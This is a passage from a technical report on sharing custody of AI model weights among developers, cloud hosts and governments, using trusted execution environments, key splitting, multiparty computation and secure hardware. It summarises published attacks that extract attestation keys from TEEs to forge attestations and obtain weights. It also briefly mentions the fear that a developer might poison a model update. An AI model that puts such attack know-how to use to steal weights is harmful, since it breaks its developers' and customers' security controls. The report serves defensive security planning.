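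4. Each holder checks the signature, looks for the measurement on a list of approved software, and confirms that the chip maker has not revoked the certificate.
5. Each holder encrypts its share with the public key and sends it.
6. The TEE decrypts the shares, rebuilds the wrapping key, unwraps the data key and decrypts the weights, all in protected memory.

The host carries every message but cannot read the shares, because the private key exists only inside the TEE. If someone at the host modifies the software to write the weights to disk, the measurement changes and both holders refuse to send their shares. The same steps work for any k-of-n split.

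However, if that line was already in the software when the holders approved it, the measurement will match. The holders therefore have to review the software and every update themselves, or pay someone who can. Even careful reviewers may miss something, because an attacker can combine operations that are harmless individually. *Security Architecture Overview*, a summary of the design behind the draft SL5 standard, notes that current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. It suggests allowing only a few large operations that reviewers have checked separately and in combination.

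### Accelerator support and speed

NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely available accelerator with a confidential mode. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), this mode encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the accelerator, but not the accelerator's own memory or the direct links between accelerators. A model spread over several H100s must therefore send traffic between them through the main processor to protect it. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, also encrypts the memory and the links. In 2025, Microsoft and Google offered H100s in confidential mode on their clouds, but no cloud provider yet offered the Blackwell B100 that way.

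Two teams measured how much the protection slows a model down. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested one H100 on Google's cloud. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tested a server with eight Blackwell B200s.

| Hardware | Task | Loss of speed in confidential mode |
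|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Answers from a model with 7 billion weights | 15% |
| One H100 | Answers from a model with 30 billion weights | 17.5% |
| Four B200s | Answers from a model with 229 billion weights | About 1.5% |
| Eight B200s | Answers from the same model | About 3% |
| Eight B200s | Training of models with 41 to 43 billion weights | 10 to 13% |

The H100's operator would need 18 to 21 percent more chips to serve the same number of users. The B200 results depend heavily on the software, and standard packages lost 30 to 40 percent. Asad and Grunseid traced much of this loss to the commands that the main processor sends to the accelerator, each of which took about 16 microseconds in confidential mode instead of 3.5. In one test, a program sent about 181 commands for each step of text generation, and confidential mode made each step 2.4 times as long. When the program recorded all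 the commands once and sent them as a bundle, the slowdown fell to 4 percent.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they may have an interest in a low figure, but they describe their settings in enough detail for others to repeat the tests. They used only one server, whose eight chips have about 1.46 TB of usable memory. That is enough for a one-terabyte model, but Kimi K3 at one byte per weight would need at least two servers. They did not measure traffic between servers, which they expect to be harder to handle efficiently in confidential mode.

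Neither team tested whether the protection holds, and Wang and colleagues ran their tests without Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts the machine. But a loss of a few percent is worth accepting if a government or developer has strong reasons to keep the host from accessing the weights.

Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring this technology into production. They also report that there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services, and that attestations from different chip makers have no common format.

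### Physical attacks and stolen signing keys

Two practical attacks on TEEs published in 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, extract secrets from protected memory. Both require someone to install a device inside the server, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). The parts for either attack cost less than $1,000, so physical access is a greater obstacle than money.

TEE.fail matters most for shared custody. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), the attack extracted a complete certification key from Intel's TDX, which protected the main processors in both speed tests. An attacker with such a key could make an ordinary computer produce a false attestation containing the attacker's own public key. The developer and the customer would both see a valid signature and an approved measurement, and send their shares to the attacker. Adding more holders would not help if they all relied on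 the same signature.

The attack was on the main processor, but it also threatens the accelerator. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of NVIDIA's confidential mode, explains that the protected program on the main processor has full control over the accelerator's configuration. Someone who breaks into that program may therefore be able to get the weights from the accelerator.

AMD has added defences against some of these weaknesses, but commercial products generally do not promise to withstand physical attacks. NVIDIA, for example, does not claim to protect against sophisticated ones, such as opening the chip's package to probe its memory. Fully fixing the weakness behind both 2025 attacks would require changing the processor's memory-encryption hardware, which a software update cannot do.

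The 2026 paper on AMD's chips describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from EPYC Milan, a server processor. The chip derives its attestation keys from this secret, so a thief could probably sign a false statement that the chip has the latest security updates. Key holders should remove this processor from their approved lists.

*TEE Anchor* points out that machines in guarded data centres are harder to attack physically. This helps against outsiders but is less reassuring if the developer or customer distrusts the host, because the host's own staff usually guard the building. A two-person rule can help by placing someone from another organisation at the rack, who can stop a technician from installing a device. The TEE is meant to stop a remote administrator, whom two people at the rack cannot see.

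An attacker could also buy a server of the same type and extract its key at home. To make such a key useless, the holders can inspect the chips at the site, record their identities, and refuse attestations from any others. They would have to update the list whenever the host replaces a processor. If all this fails, a limit on the site's outgoing bandwidth still slows the theft.

### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

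In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for attested key release. It is meant for developers whose models run on customers' machines. Imran Siddique, the company's chief platform officer, described the design in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*.

A manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the evidence that the hardware must provide. The developer and the custodian both sign it. The custodian runs a key broker, a service that checks the attestation against the manifest and then encrypts the model's key so that only the approved program can read it. The broker accepts only a manifest chosen in advance. Otherwise, someone could write a more permissive one, sign it with their own keys and submit it with the request for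 the model's key.

Authorisation under the standard also expires. If the program does not renew it at set intervals, it must stop serving the model and erase its key. This gives the key holders some power over a running server, which they lack if they only approve its start. But a lost connection or a dispute could also shut down a government's model during urgent work, so the customer needs to negotiate the interval carefully. Siddique warns that a program's internal record of having stopped does not prove that it erased the key from memory.

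In Siddique's test, the broker released the key for an approved measurement and withheld it for an altered one. But this public example uses synthetic attestations and a placeholder key, with no model or protected hardware. The standard's 91 published tests also check only the logic, as Pogorelec reported in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026). They omit the cryptographic check of the accelerator. OPAQUE says it has separately run the exchange on an H100 and on Intel and AMD servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds.

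The standard is still a preview and does not solve the problem of stolen signing keys, as OPAQUE acknowledges. Requiring two signatures on a manifest also does not divide custody if the custodian's broker stores the whole key. An administrator who can extract that key can decrypt the weights without any attestation, so the copy threshold is one. A customer acting as custodian could decrypt the developer's weights this way. Two brokers, each with one share of the key and separate administrators, would raise the threshold to two, as long as nobody could defeat the attestation.

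### Computing on weights in shares

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate a result without any of them seeing the secret inputs. Each party holds a share of every weight, and no computer ever assembles the model.

Suppose a host and a customer want to multiply an input of 3 by a weight of 5 without either knowing the weight. Working modulo 17, the developer can split 5 into 9 for the host and 13 for the customer, because 9 + 13 = 22, and 22 − 17 = 5.

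| | Host | Customer | Sum modulo 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the weight | 9 | 13 | 5 |
| Share multiplied by the input, 3 | 27, or 10 | 39, or 5 | 15 |

The parties did not have to communicate, and their results add up to 15, which is 3 × 5. But if they revealed that total, both could divide it by 3 and learn the weight. So they keep the result as two shares, 10 and 5, and use those in the next layer of the model.

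This makes the next multiplication harder. Suppose the next weight is 4, split into shares of 14 and 7. The product is (10 + 5) × (14 + 7). The host can calculate 10 × 14 and the customer 5 × 7, but 10 × 7 and 5 × 14 each need one number from each party.

The usual solution is to prepare shares of two random numbers and their product in advance, such as 2, 3 and 6. Neither party knows these numbers. Together the parties reveal only the differences between the real values and the random ones, 15 − 2 = 13 and 4 − 3 = 1. The product is (13 + 2) × (1 + 3) = 13 × 1 + 13 × 3 + 1 × 2 + 6 = 60, or 9 modulo 17. This sum multiplies hidden numbers only by public ones, so each party can calculate its own share of the result. Each multiplication of two hidden numbers uses up fresh random numbers, and each layer needs at least one exchange of messages.

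Nonlinear steps take much more computation and communication. Suppose the model has to set a value to zero unless it is above 8. The host cannot tell from its share of 10 whether it is, because the total is 15 if the customer holds 5 but only 2 if the customer holds 9. The parties have to compare the hidden number with 8 bit by bit, which takes many more joint multiplications and messages. Language models also use exponentials and divisions, which the parties have to approximate with long series of additions and multiplications.

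In 2023 a cryptographic system called PUMA took about five minutes to produce one token from a model with seven billion weights. In Wang and colleagues' test, the H100 in normal mode gave each user about 28 tokens per second from a model of similar size. That is over 8,000 times faster, though the hardware was different. If PUMA's time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model that used all of them would take about half a day per token. Newer systems may be faster, but *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) still judged cryptographic methods of this kind too slow for real-time or large-scale use.

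With two parties, copying the weights requires both of them, even while the model runs, and neither has to trust a chip maker to keep the other out. But either party can stop the service at any time. For now, the method might suit a small classifier that handles a few sensitive requests, but not a frontier model.

### Giving each party different layers

An approach that needs less computing is to divide the model by layers, the stages through which it processes text. The host could run the first 50 layers of a 100-layer model and the customer the other 50. Developers already spread layers across chips in a similar way, so the software exists, and the split adds little computing. The main drawback is delay. If a message takes 10 milliseconds each way between the two sites, every token takes at least 20 milliseconds longer, which limits a single conversation to 50 tokens per second.

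Each party has half the weights in readable form, so this is not split knowledge. It resembles cutting a key in half, where the missing half may be easier to work out than the whole. For example, suppose the missing layer is a very simple one that takes in two numbers and calculates two results, each a weighted sum of the inputs. If the party without it sends it 1 and 0, the results are the two weights applied to the first number. Sending 0 and 1 reveals the other two. An attacker who could choose the inputs and see exact results could recover all the weights of a layer of this kind with 10,000 inputs after 10,000 such queries.

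The missing half of a real model contains many layers with nonlinear steps between them, so this method would not recover it directly. But the host could train new layers to imitate the missing ones. It would have half the model and the exact inputs to the other half, much more than an outsider has when distilling a model from its answers. Rebuilding 50 layers of a frontier model would probably still take a lot of computing, but rebuilding only the last two might take little, so the developer should not give one party nearly all the layers.

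Some designs for "unextractable" models, which no participant is supposed to be able to assemble, also change the parts regularly. For example, if one party multiplies by 6 and the next by 4, the model multiplies by 24 overall, and the parties can switch to 12 and 2 without changing the result. A thief who has the old 6 and the new 2 gets 12 instead of 24. Like issuing new shares of a key, this protects against someone who steals the parts at different times. It does not stop two participants from combining their current parts or one participant from training replacements.

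Other schemes transform the weights and give the whole transformed model to the user. Yang and colleagues examined one called TaylorMLP, which lets people run a model on their own machines but deliberately makes it up to eight times slower. They recovered the original weights from a single released version. They also argue that preventing such recovery is a weak goal, because an attacker may be able to run the model efficiently without the exact original weights. Even a perfect transformation of this kind would not be enough for custody, because someone who can run the whole transformed model alone already has what a thief wants, though in a slower form.

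### A secure weight module

In most TEEs, the security of the weights depends on dozens of hardware and software components, and a flaw in any one may expose the weights. Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module that would replace these components with one device. It would store the weights and run the model inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and would accept only a few commands, such as a request to answer a prompt.

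The module would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy data. The weights would go into memory that can be written only once. Prompts, intermediate results and answers would use a separate memory, and the fixed connections between the two memories would not let weights through. Another circuit would monitor the chip for invalid operations. Because the design is simpler than an ordinary accelerator's, engineers might be able to prove mathematically that some of its protections work.

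A one-terabyte model fills several chips, so either the enclosure has to hold them all, with enough power and cooling, or several modules have to exchange data over encrypted links. Gekker and colleagues suggest aiming for a slowdown of less than 10 percent.

The complete module is expected to be several years away. Leading firms estimate that tamper resistance against the most capable states will take 18 months to four years to develop, and the main existing standard for cryptographic devices was not written with such attackers in mind. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp et al., 2025) also lists protection against state-level tampering as an open challenge. *Security Architecture Overview* warns that customers cannot influence a design after its main features are settled, so a developer that wants such hardware needs to approach chip makers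 early.

Even a perfect module would not prevent distillation. It could make distillation harder by returning only the few most likely tokens instead of a full list of probabilities, hiding the model's intermediate reasoning, or adding a little noise, but these measures also make the model less useful for some purposes. Decades of research show which operations are safe to allow on an HSM, but no comparable research exists for AI inference.

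The owner would also have to trust the chip maker. Each module needs a signing key to prove that it is genuine. If the maker installs the key, it could keep a copy or issue a certificate that falsely identifies an ordinary server as a module. The key holders would then release the wrapping key to that server, and anyone who controlled it and had the encrypted weights could decrypt them. An intruder in the maker's certificate system could also issue false certificates, as DigiNotar's intruder did for websites. A government might also be able to order the maker to cooperate. Attested key release on today's chips requires the same trust.

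A second certificate would reduce this risk. When a module arrives, the developer and the customer could inspect it together, have it generate a new signing key internally, and certify that key themselves. The holders would release their shares only to modules with both certificates. The maker could then no longer pass off another machine as a module, but it could still hide a flaw in the real ones. Independent laboratories could take some modules apart to look for flaws, though they might miss a subtle one.

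Using two makers solves this problem less easily than it does for network encryption. The SL5 design sends traffic between sites through two encryptors from different suppliers, so a flaw in one does not expose the data. But two modules from different makers would each contain readable weights, and a flaw in either would be enough to expose them. To avoid this, the owner would have to divide the computation between the modules and accept either the overhead of multiparty computation or the weaknesses of divided layers.

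The table compares the four methods when two independent parties share custody.

| Method | Who could still copy the weights | Cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key release after attestation | Anyone who can forge an attestation or read protected memory; the chip maker; whoever can hide an export function in approved software | 1 to 3% of speed on well-configured B200s; 15 to 18% on one H100 | Hardware on sale, but vulnerable to physical attacks |
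| Multiparty computation | Both parties together | Orders of magnitude slower | Research on models far smaller than the frontier |
| Different layers for each party | Both parties together; one party may be able to train replacements for the missing layers | Little extra computing, but a delay for every token | Software exists; secrecy is unproven |
| Secure weight module | The chip maker; a state that can defeat the tamper protection | New hardware; target of under 10% of speed | Several years away |

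## Dividing custody among developer, cloud host and government

Attested key release lets a model run on machines the developer doesn't control, but someone still has to hold the shares of the key. When the customer is a government, the choice of holders determines who can copy the model and who can switch off a system the government may depend on.

### The delivery to Los Alamos

In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Microsoft would help deploy it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025). In May, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of the model o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. Vox does not report whether OpenAI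 had encrypted the weights, and if it had not, only the locks and guards protected them in transit.

The computers at Los Alamos National Laboratory have no connection to the internet. Researchers first used OpenAI's o3 for many kinds of science, but by late August 2025 the laboratory's Venado supercomputer was on a classified network, running o3 for national security research at three nuclear weapons laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). A move like this changes who can reach the weights, so the contract should require the customer to tell the developer first. It should also name the operator, because a private company may run a government-owned site from day to day, as Triad National Security does at Los Alamos for the Energy Department.

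### One delivery from start to finish

Suppose a developer sends a one-terabyte model to a government site with no outside network connection. The government owns and guards the building, and a cloud host runs the servers. The developer and the government each hold one share of the wrapping key, and a server needs both. The table assumes that the chips' protection works unless someone defeats it. It omits the developer as a possible copier because the developer already has the master copy.

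| Step | Who acts | Who else could get a usable copy |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Two developer custodians, while a government officer watches | Anyone who has tampered with the developer's machine |
| Transport | One courier from the developer and one from the government | Nobody, though the couriers could copy the encrypted file |
| Receipt and hash check | The government's account manager and a host technician | Nobody, because the site has only one share |
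| Release of key shares | One key officer at the developer and one at the government | Anyone who can forge an attestation |
| Start | The host's operators | Anyone who can read the servers' protected memory |
| Restart after failure | The two key officers and the host's operators | Anyone who can forge an attestation or read protected memory |
| Model update | The same people as for the first delivery | The same people, now for two versions |
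| Emergency access | Two government officials, who open a sealed copy of the developer's share | The government alone |
| Witnessed destruction | The government's manager, a host technician and a developer witness | Anyone who has kept readable weights or a data key |

Before the drives leave, the government officer and the custodians use an HSM to test both shares on the file. The officer then takes the government's share back by a different route from the drives.

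The Navy would let one person carry an encrypted drive, but adding a second courier from another employer costs little and makes it harder to copy the file in transit and keep the copy until both key shares leak. At the site, the manager checks the seals and the hash, then sends the developer a receipt for its register the same day. The government will probably not let drives leave once someone has connected them to a classified machine, so the manager destroys them in front of a witness.

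Since the site has no outside connection, people have to carry the messages that release the key. The server's attestation is small enough for a government official to inspect for secrets, take out on a disc and send to the developer. The developer encrypts its share so that only that server can read it, and the official carries the reply back in. This might take an hour if someone is on duty at both ends. The developer could instead keep its share in an HSM at the site with two of its own employees, but the share would then be in a government-controlled building.

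A server that loses power also loses the weights from its memory and needs both shares again, possibly outside working hours. To avoid the wait, the holders can approve restarts in advance. The chip then stores the data key in a form that only the same chip, running the same software, can decrypt. This makes restarts quick but means the developer can no longer prevent them.

An update is a complete new file with its own data key and hash. The site should keep the old version until the government has tested the new one, and the developer should have to keep releasing its share for the old version during the tests. Otherwise the developer could force an update on the government by withholding the share needed to restart the model already in service.

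At the end of the contract, the developer's witness sees that the file's hash matches just before the technician destroys the file, its backups and any stored data keys. If the government refuses to let the witness in, the developer can still destroy its own key share. This makes the encrypted copies at the site useless unless a data key or a sealed copy of the share survives there.

### Four ways to allocate the shares

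The table compares four allocations, with thresholds given as the number of organisations that hold shares. It assumes that the holders can get the encrypted file and combine their shares on a computer of their own. The last column assumes 20 starts a week (1,040 a year) and a 1 percent chance that each holder fails to answer within the hour.

| Who must agree | Copy threshold | Stop threshold | Who can copy without the developer | Late starts a year |
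|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer and government | 2 | 1 | Nobody | 21 |
| Developer, host and government | 3 | 1 | Nobody | 31 |
| Any two of developer, host and government | 2 | 2 | Government and host | 0.3 |
| Any two of developer, government and neutral holder | 2 | 2 | Government and neutral holder | 0.3 |

The host can switch off running servers under any of these allocations, so the stop thresholds apply only to the release of the key.

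The government and the host make a weak pair of custodians. The host wants to keep the government's business, and its staff need the government's permission to enter the site. If both are in one country, they also answer to the same courts. A government that wanted a copy of the weights might only have to ask the host. For the same reason, requiring all three shares may add little protection over requiring only the developer's and the government's, and it delays ten more starts a year.

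The developer and the host are often business partners, since the host sells access to the developer's models. Together they pose little extra danger to ordinary weights, which the developer could hand over anyway. But if the government has trained its copy further on classified documents, the any-two-of-three rule would let the two companies unlock that copy without the government's consent. The government should insist that unlocking such a copy always requires its own share.

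The developer and the government are better checks on each other because they may disagree about how the model is used. But an American developer and the US government answer to the same federal courts. A neutral holder, such as an escrow agent, has less reason to take sides if both pay it equally. A foreign holder would also bring in a second legal system, though the government might not trust that holder.

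### The developer's veto

If the government and another holder can rebuild the key without the developer, they can copy the model even if the developer refuses. Any way of splitting the key that prevents this gives the developer a veto, because its refusal is enough to keep the system from starting.

In 2026 the US Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, fell out with Anthropic over the company's supposed veto on the use of Claude on military systems. During negotiations, Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. On 27 February he announced that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk. The department then warned in a memorandum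 that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour during military operations.

The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records undisputed evidence that once Anthropic provides its model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy or see the department's prompts. Its restrictions on use are purely contractual. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company had told an appeals court in April that it had no "kill switch".

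The government then narrowed its argument to updates, saying that Anthropic might secretly poison a later version. The cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it, but a test might miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances. A split key does not protect against this, because if the developer registers a poisoned model, its hash will match the register.

On 27 August the court ruled the designation unlawful. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal, and a case over a separate designation was still open in Washington.

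If the site had needed a share from Anthropic each time it started the model, Anthropic would actually have had the power that the department feared. Military customers are therefore likely to reject a 2-of-2 split with the developer. The deployment that the court described does not give the developer a veto, but after delivery the developer has to rely on the government and its contractors to prevent copying.

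A government can reduce the harm from a veto by keeping another developer's model ready, without changing who holds the keys. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, while retraining the people who rely on it takes much longer. Staff would therefore need regular practice with the second model.

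### Three compromises

Each holder can keep its share in an HSM that releases it only to an attested server, under a rule that no two holders can change together. The government and a neutral holder could then start the model without the developer, but they would have to defeat the HSMs or the servers' chips to copy it. With these protections in place, letting any two of the developer, the government and the neutral holder start the model seems best for a system that the government depends on. If the developer still insists that its share be required, the parties can make its veto slower or easier to override.

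One option is to require the share for loading the model but not for continued running. If the share is then refused, the site loses its servers only as they fail. Suppose the site has 20 groups of chips, the host postpones planned restarts, and each group runs for 30 days on average before a fault. If faults strike at random, about 20 × e^(−t/30) groups are still running after t days, which is about seven after one month, three after two months and one after three months. The government gets time to replace the model, but a single power cut could end the service at once.

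Time-limited keys, like the expiring authorisations in OPAQUE's standard, make the notice period more predictable. In March the Defense Department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. To guarantee that much notice, the developer could issue a 210-day authorisation every 30 days, so that 180 days remain if a renewal doesn't arrive. The authorisation also has to cover restarts, and the server needs a clock that the host can't turn back.

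The third compromise is an emergency release that the developer learns about afterwards. In the delivery example, officials opened a sealed copy of the developer's share, which left the government with both shares and the file. Locking the emergency share in an HSM at the site would be safer. Two officials could use it immediately for, say, ten starts on approved servers. Further starts would need a code from the neutral holder, who would tell the developer that the emergency share had been used. The notice could give the date and number of starts without describing the operation.

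The order on the Anthropic dispute helps explain why disclosure should come later. A department official said that, in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to the restrictions. He regarded this as giving the company an approval role in military decisions. Notifying the developer afterward avoids that problem and still lets it know that someone has used its share. But this is less useful for enforcing restrictions on use, because the operation may be over before the developer can object.

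### Orders from a government

A government may not need a share of custody to stop a model from being used. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees, and it disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the directive. Anthropic disagreed with the decision and said it was working to restore access.

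Such an order could also leave a developer without a quorum. If three of five key officers must take part and three of the five are foreign nationals, the two who remain cannot start anything. It's unclear whether holding a key share would count as access to the model, but a cautious company would probably assume so. A developer should therefore check that it could still reach a quorum if an order excluded everyone of a particular nationality or all noncitizens.

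At the February meeting, Hegseth warned that the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions. This points to a serious objection to shared custody within one country, since the state can compel or seize every share on its territory. A 3-of-3 split among an American developer, an American host and the US government has a nominal copy threshold of three, but the government may be able to obtain the other two shares and copy the model alone.

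Courts provide some protection, but they can't undo the copying of weights. Anthropic sued on 9 March and got a preliminary injunction against the designation on 26 March, 27 days after Hegseth's announcement. If the holders' HSMs waited 30 days before releasing readable weights, there would be time for a similar challenge. A state that ignored the courts might try to break the HSMs rather than wait.

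Another reply is to place shares abroad. Suppose any k of n holders can rebuild the key, and one state can compel d of them. The state can copy the model if d is at least k, and block its use if d is at least n − k + 1. To prevent both in a 2-of-3 split, each holder has to be in a different country. In a 3-of-5 split, no country can have more than two holders, so at least three countries are needed.

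Under these rules, no government could start its own system without help from abroad. Few governments would accept that for a military or intelligence system, especially after the Defense Department's reaction to the idea of a domestic company with a veto. The June directive also suggests that a state could forbid its citizens to cooperate with foreign holders. Shares abroad can therefore make compelled copying harder but also make it easier for a state to stop the model. They are also pointless if the developer keeps a master copy at home that its government can demand, so the master's key would have to be spread across countries too.

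Tamper-resistant hardware makes seizure harder because the state must break into a device that may erase its keys first. The protection is weaker against a state that owns the building and can take its time, or that can order the chip maker to help. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study of weight security, proposes that the US government own highly secure data centres and run them in partnership with companies, as it does its national laboratories. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also asks the government to release anti-tamper technology, some of which it has previously declined to share. These measures could help a great deal against foreign spies, but a developer would be unwise to rely on them against the government that supplied them.

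Shared custody of a model on one government's classified network mainly protects against dishonest staff, the host and foreign intelligence services. It may also require the home government to involve more people, some of whom might refuse or go to court.

### Custody shared by several states

Two or more states could hold a model jointly, each with a share of the key, but they would need ways to check on one another. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examined how countries such as the United States and China could verify each other's compliance with agreements on AI. In one proposal, which comes close to joint custody, a state would let another evaluate its model by loading it into a trusted execution environment (TEE) that runs only code both sides have approved. Neither state would see the other's secrets, and comparing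 the weights would confirm that the tested model was the one deployed.

A jointly held model could use the same method. Each state would release its share only to a trusted execution environment (TEE) running approved code, and inspectors from both states would stand at the racks as the two people in a two-person rule. Either state could stop the model by refusing to release its share.

The states would have to agree on a data centre that both trusted not to leak, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Whichever country it was in could seize the machines. Inspectors would count the chips, and cameras would record any that left. Scher and Thiergart suggest strict limits on outgoing data to keep the chips from joining a large training run elsewhere. These limits would also slow any theft of the weights.

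The hardest thing to verify is that nobody already has a copy. If one state trained the model before the two divided the key, it could have kept a copy of the weights, and no inspection of the joint site would reveal this. The states could avoid the problem by training the model at the joint site from the start. Otherwise they would have to track the chips that could run a hidden copy. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and inspectors can follow them from the factory. But a state needs far fewer chips to run a model than to train one, so a small hidden group of chips might escape notice.

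In 2024 most of the methods Scher and Thiergart described still needed years of research, and they warned that existing chips might not withstand attacks by capable states. The physical attacks on TEEs published the following year support that warning. One device they described is a secure processor that monitors an AI chip, inside an enclosure that can destroy the chip if someone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test this device in less than two years and then add it to existing chips. Physical inspections could begin immediately, and they argue that such access can often substitute for technology that isn't ready.

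A project with more than two member states could require any three of five shares, so that no single member could end it by leaving. But three close allies could then copy the model without the other two. To prevent this, the members would have to count an alliance as one holder and give it no more than two shares, even if it included four of the five governments.
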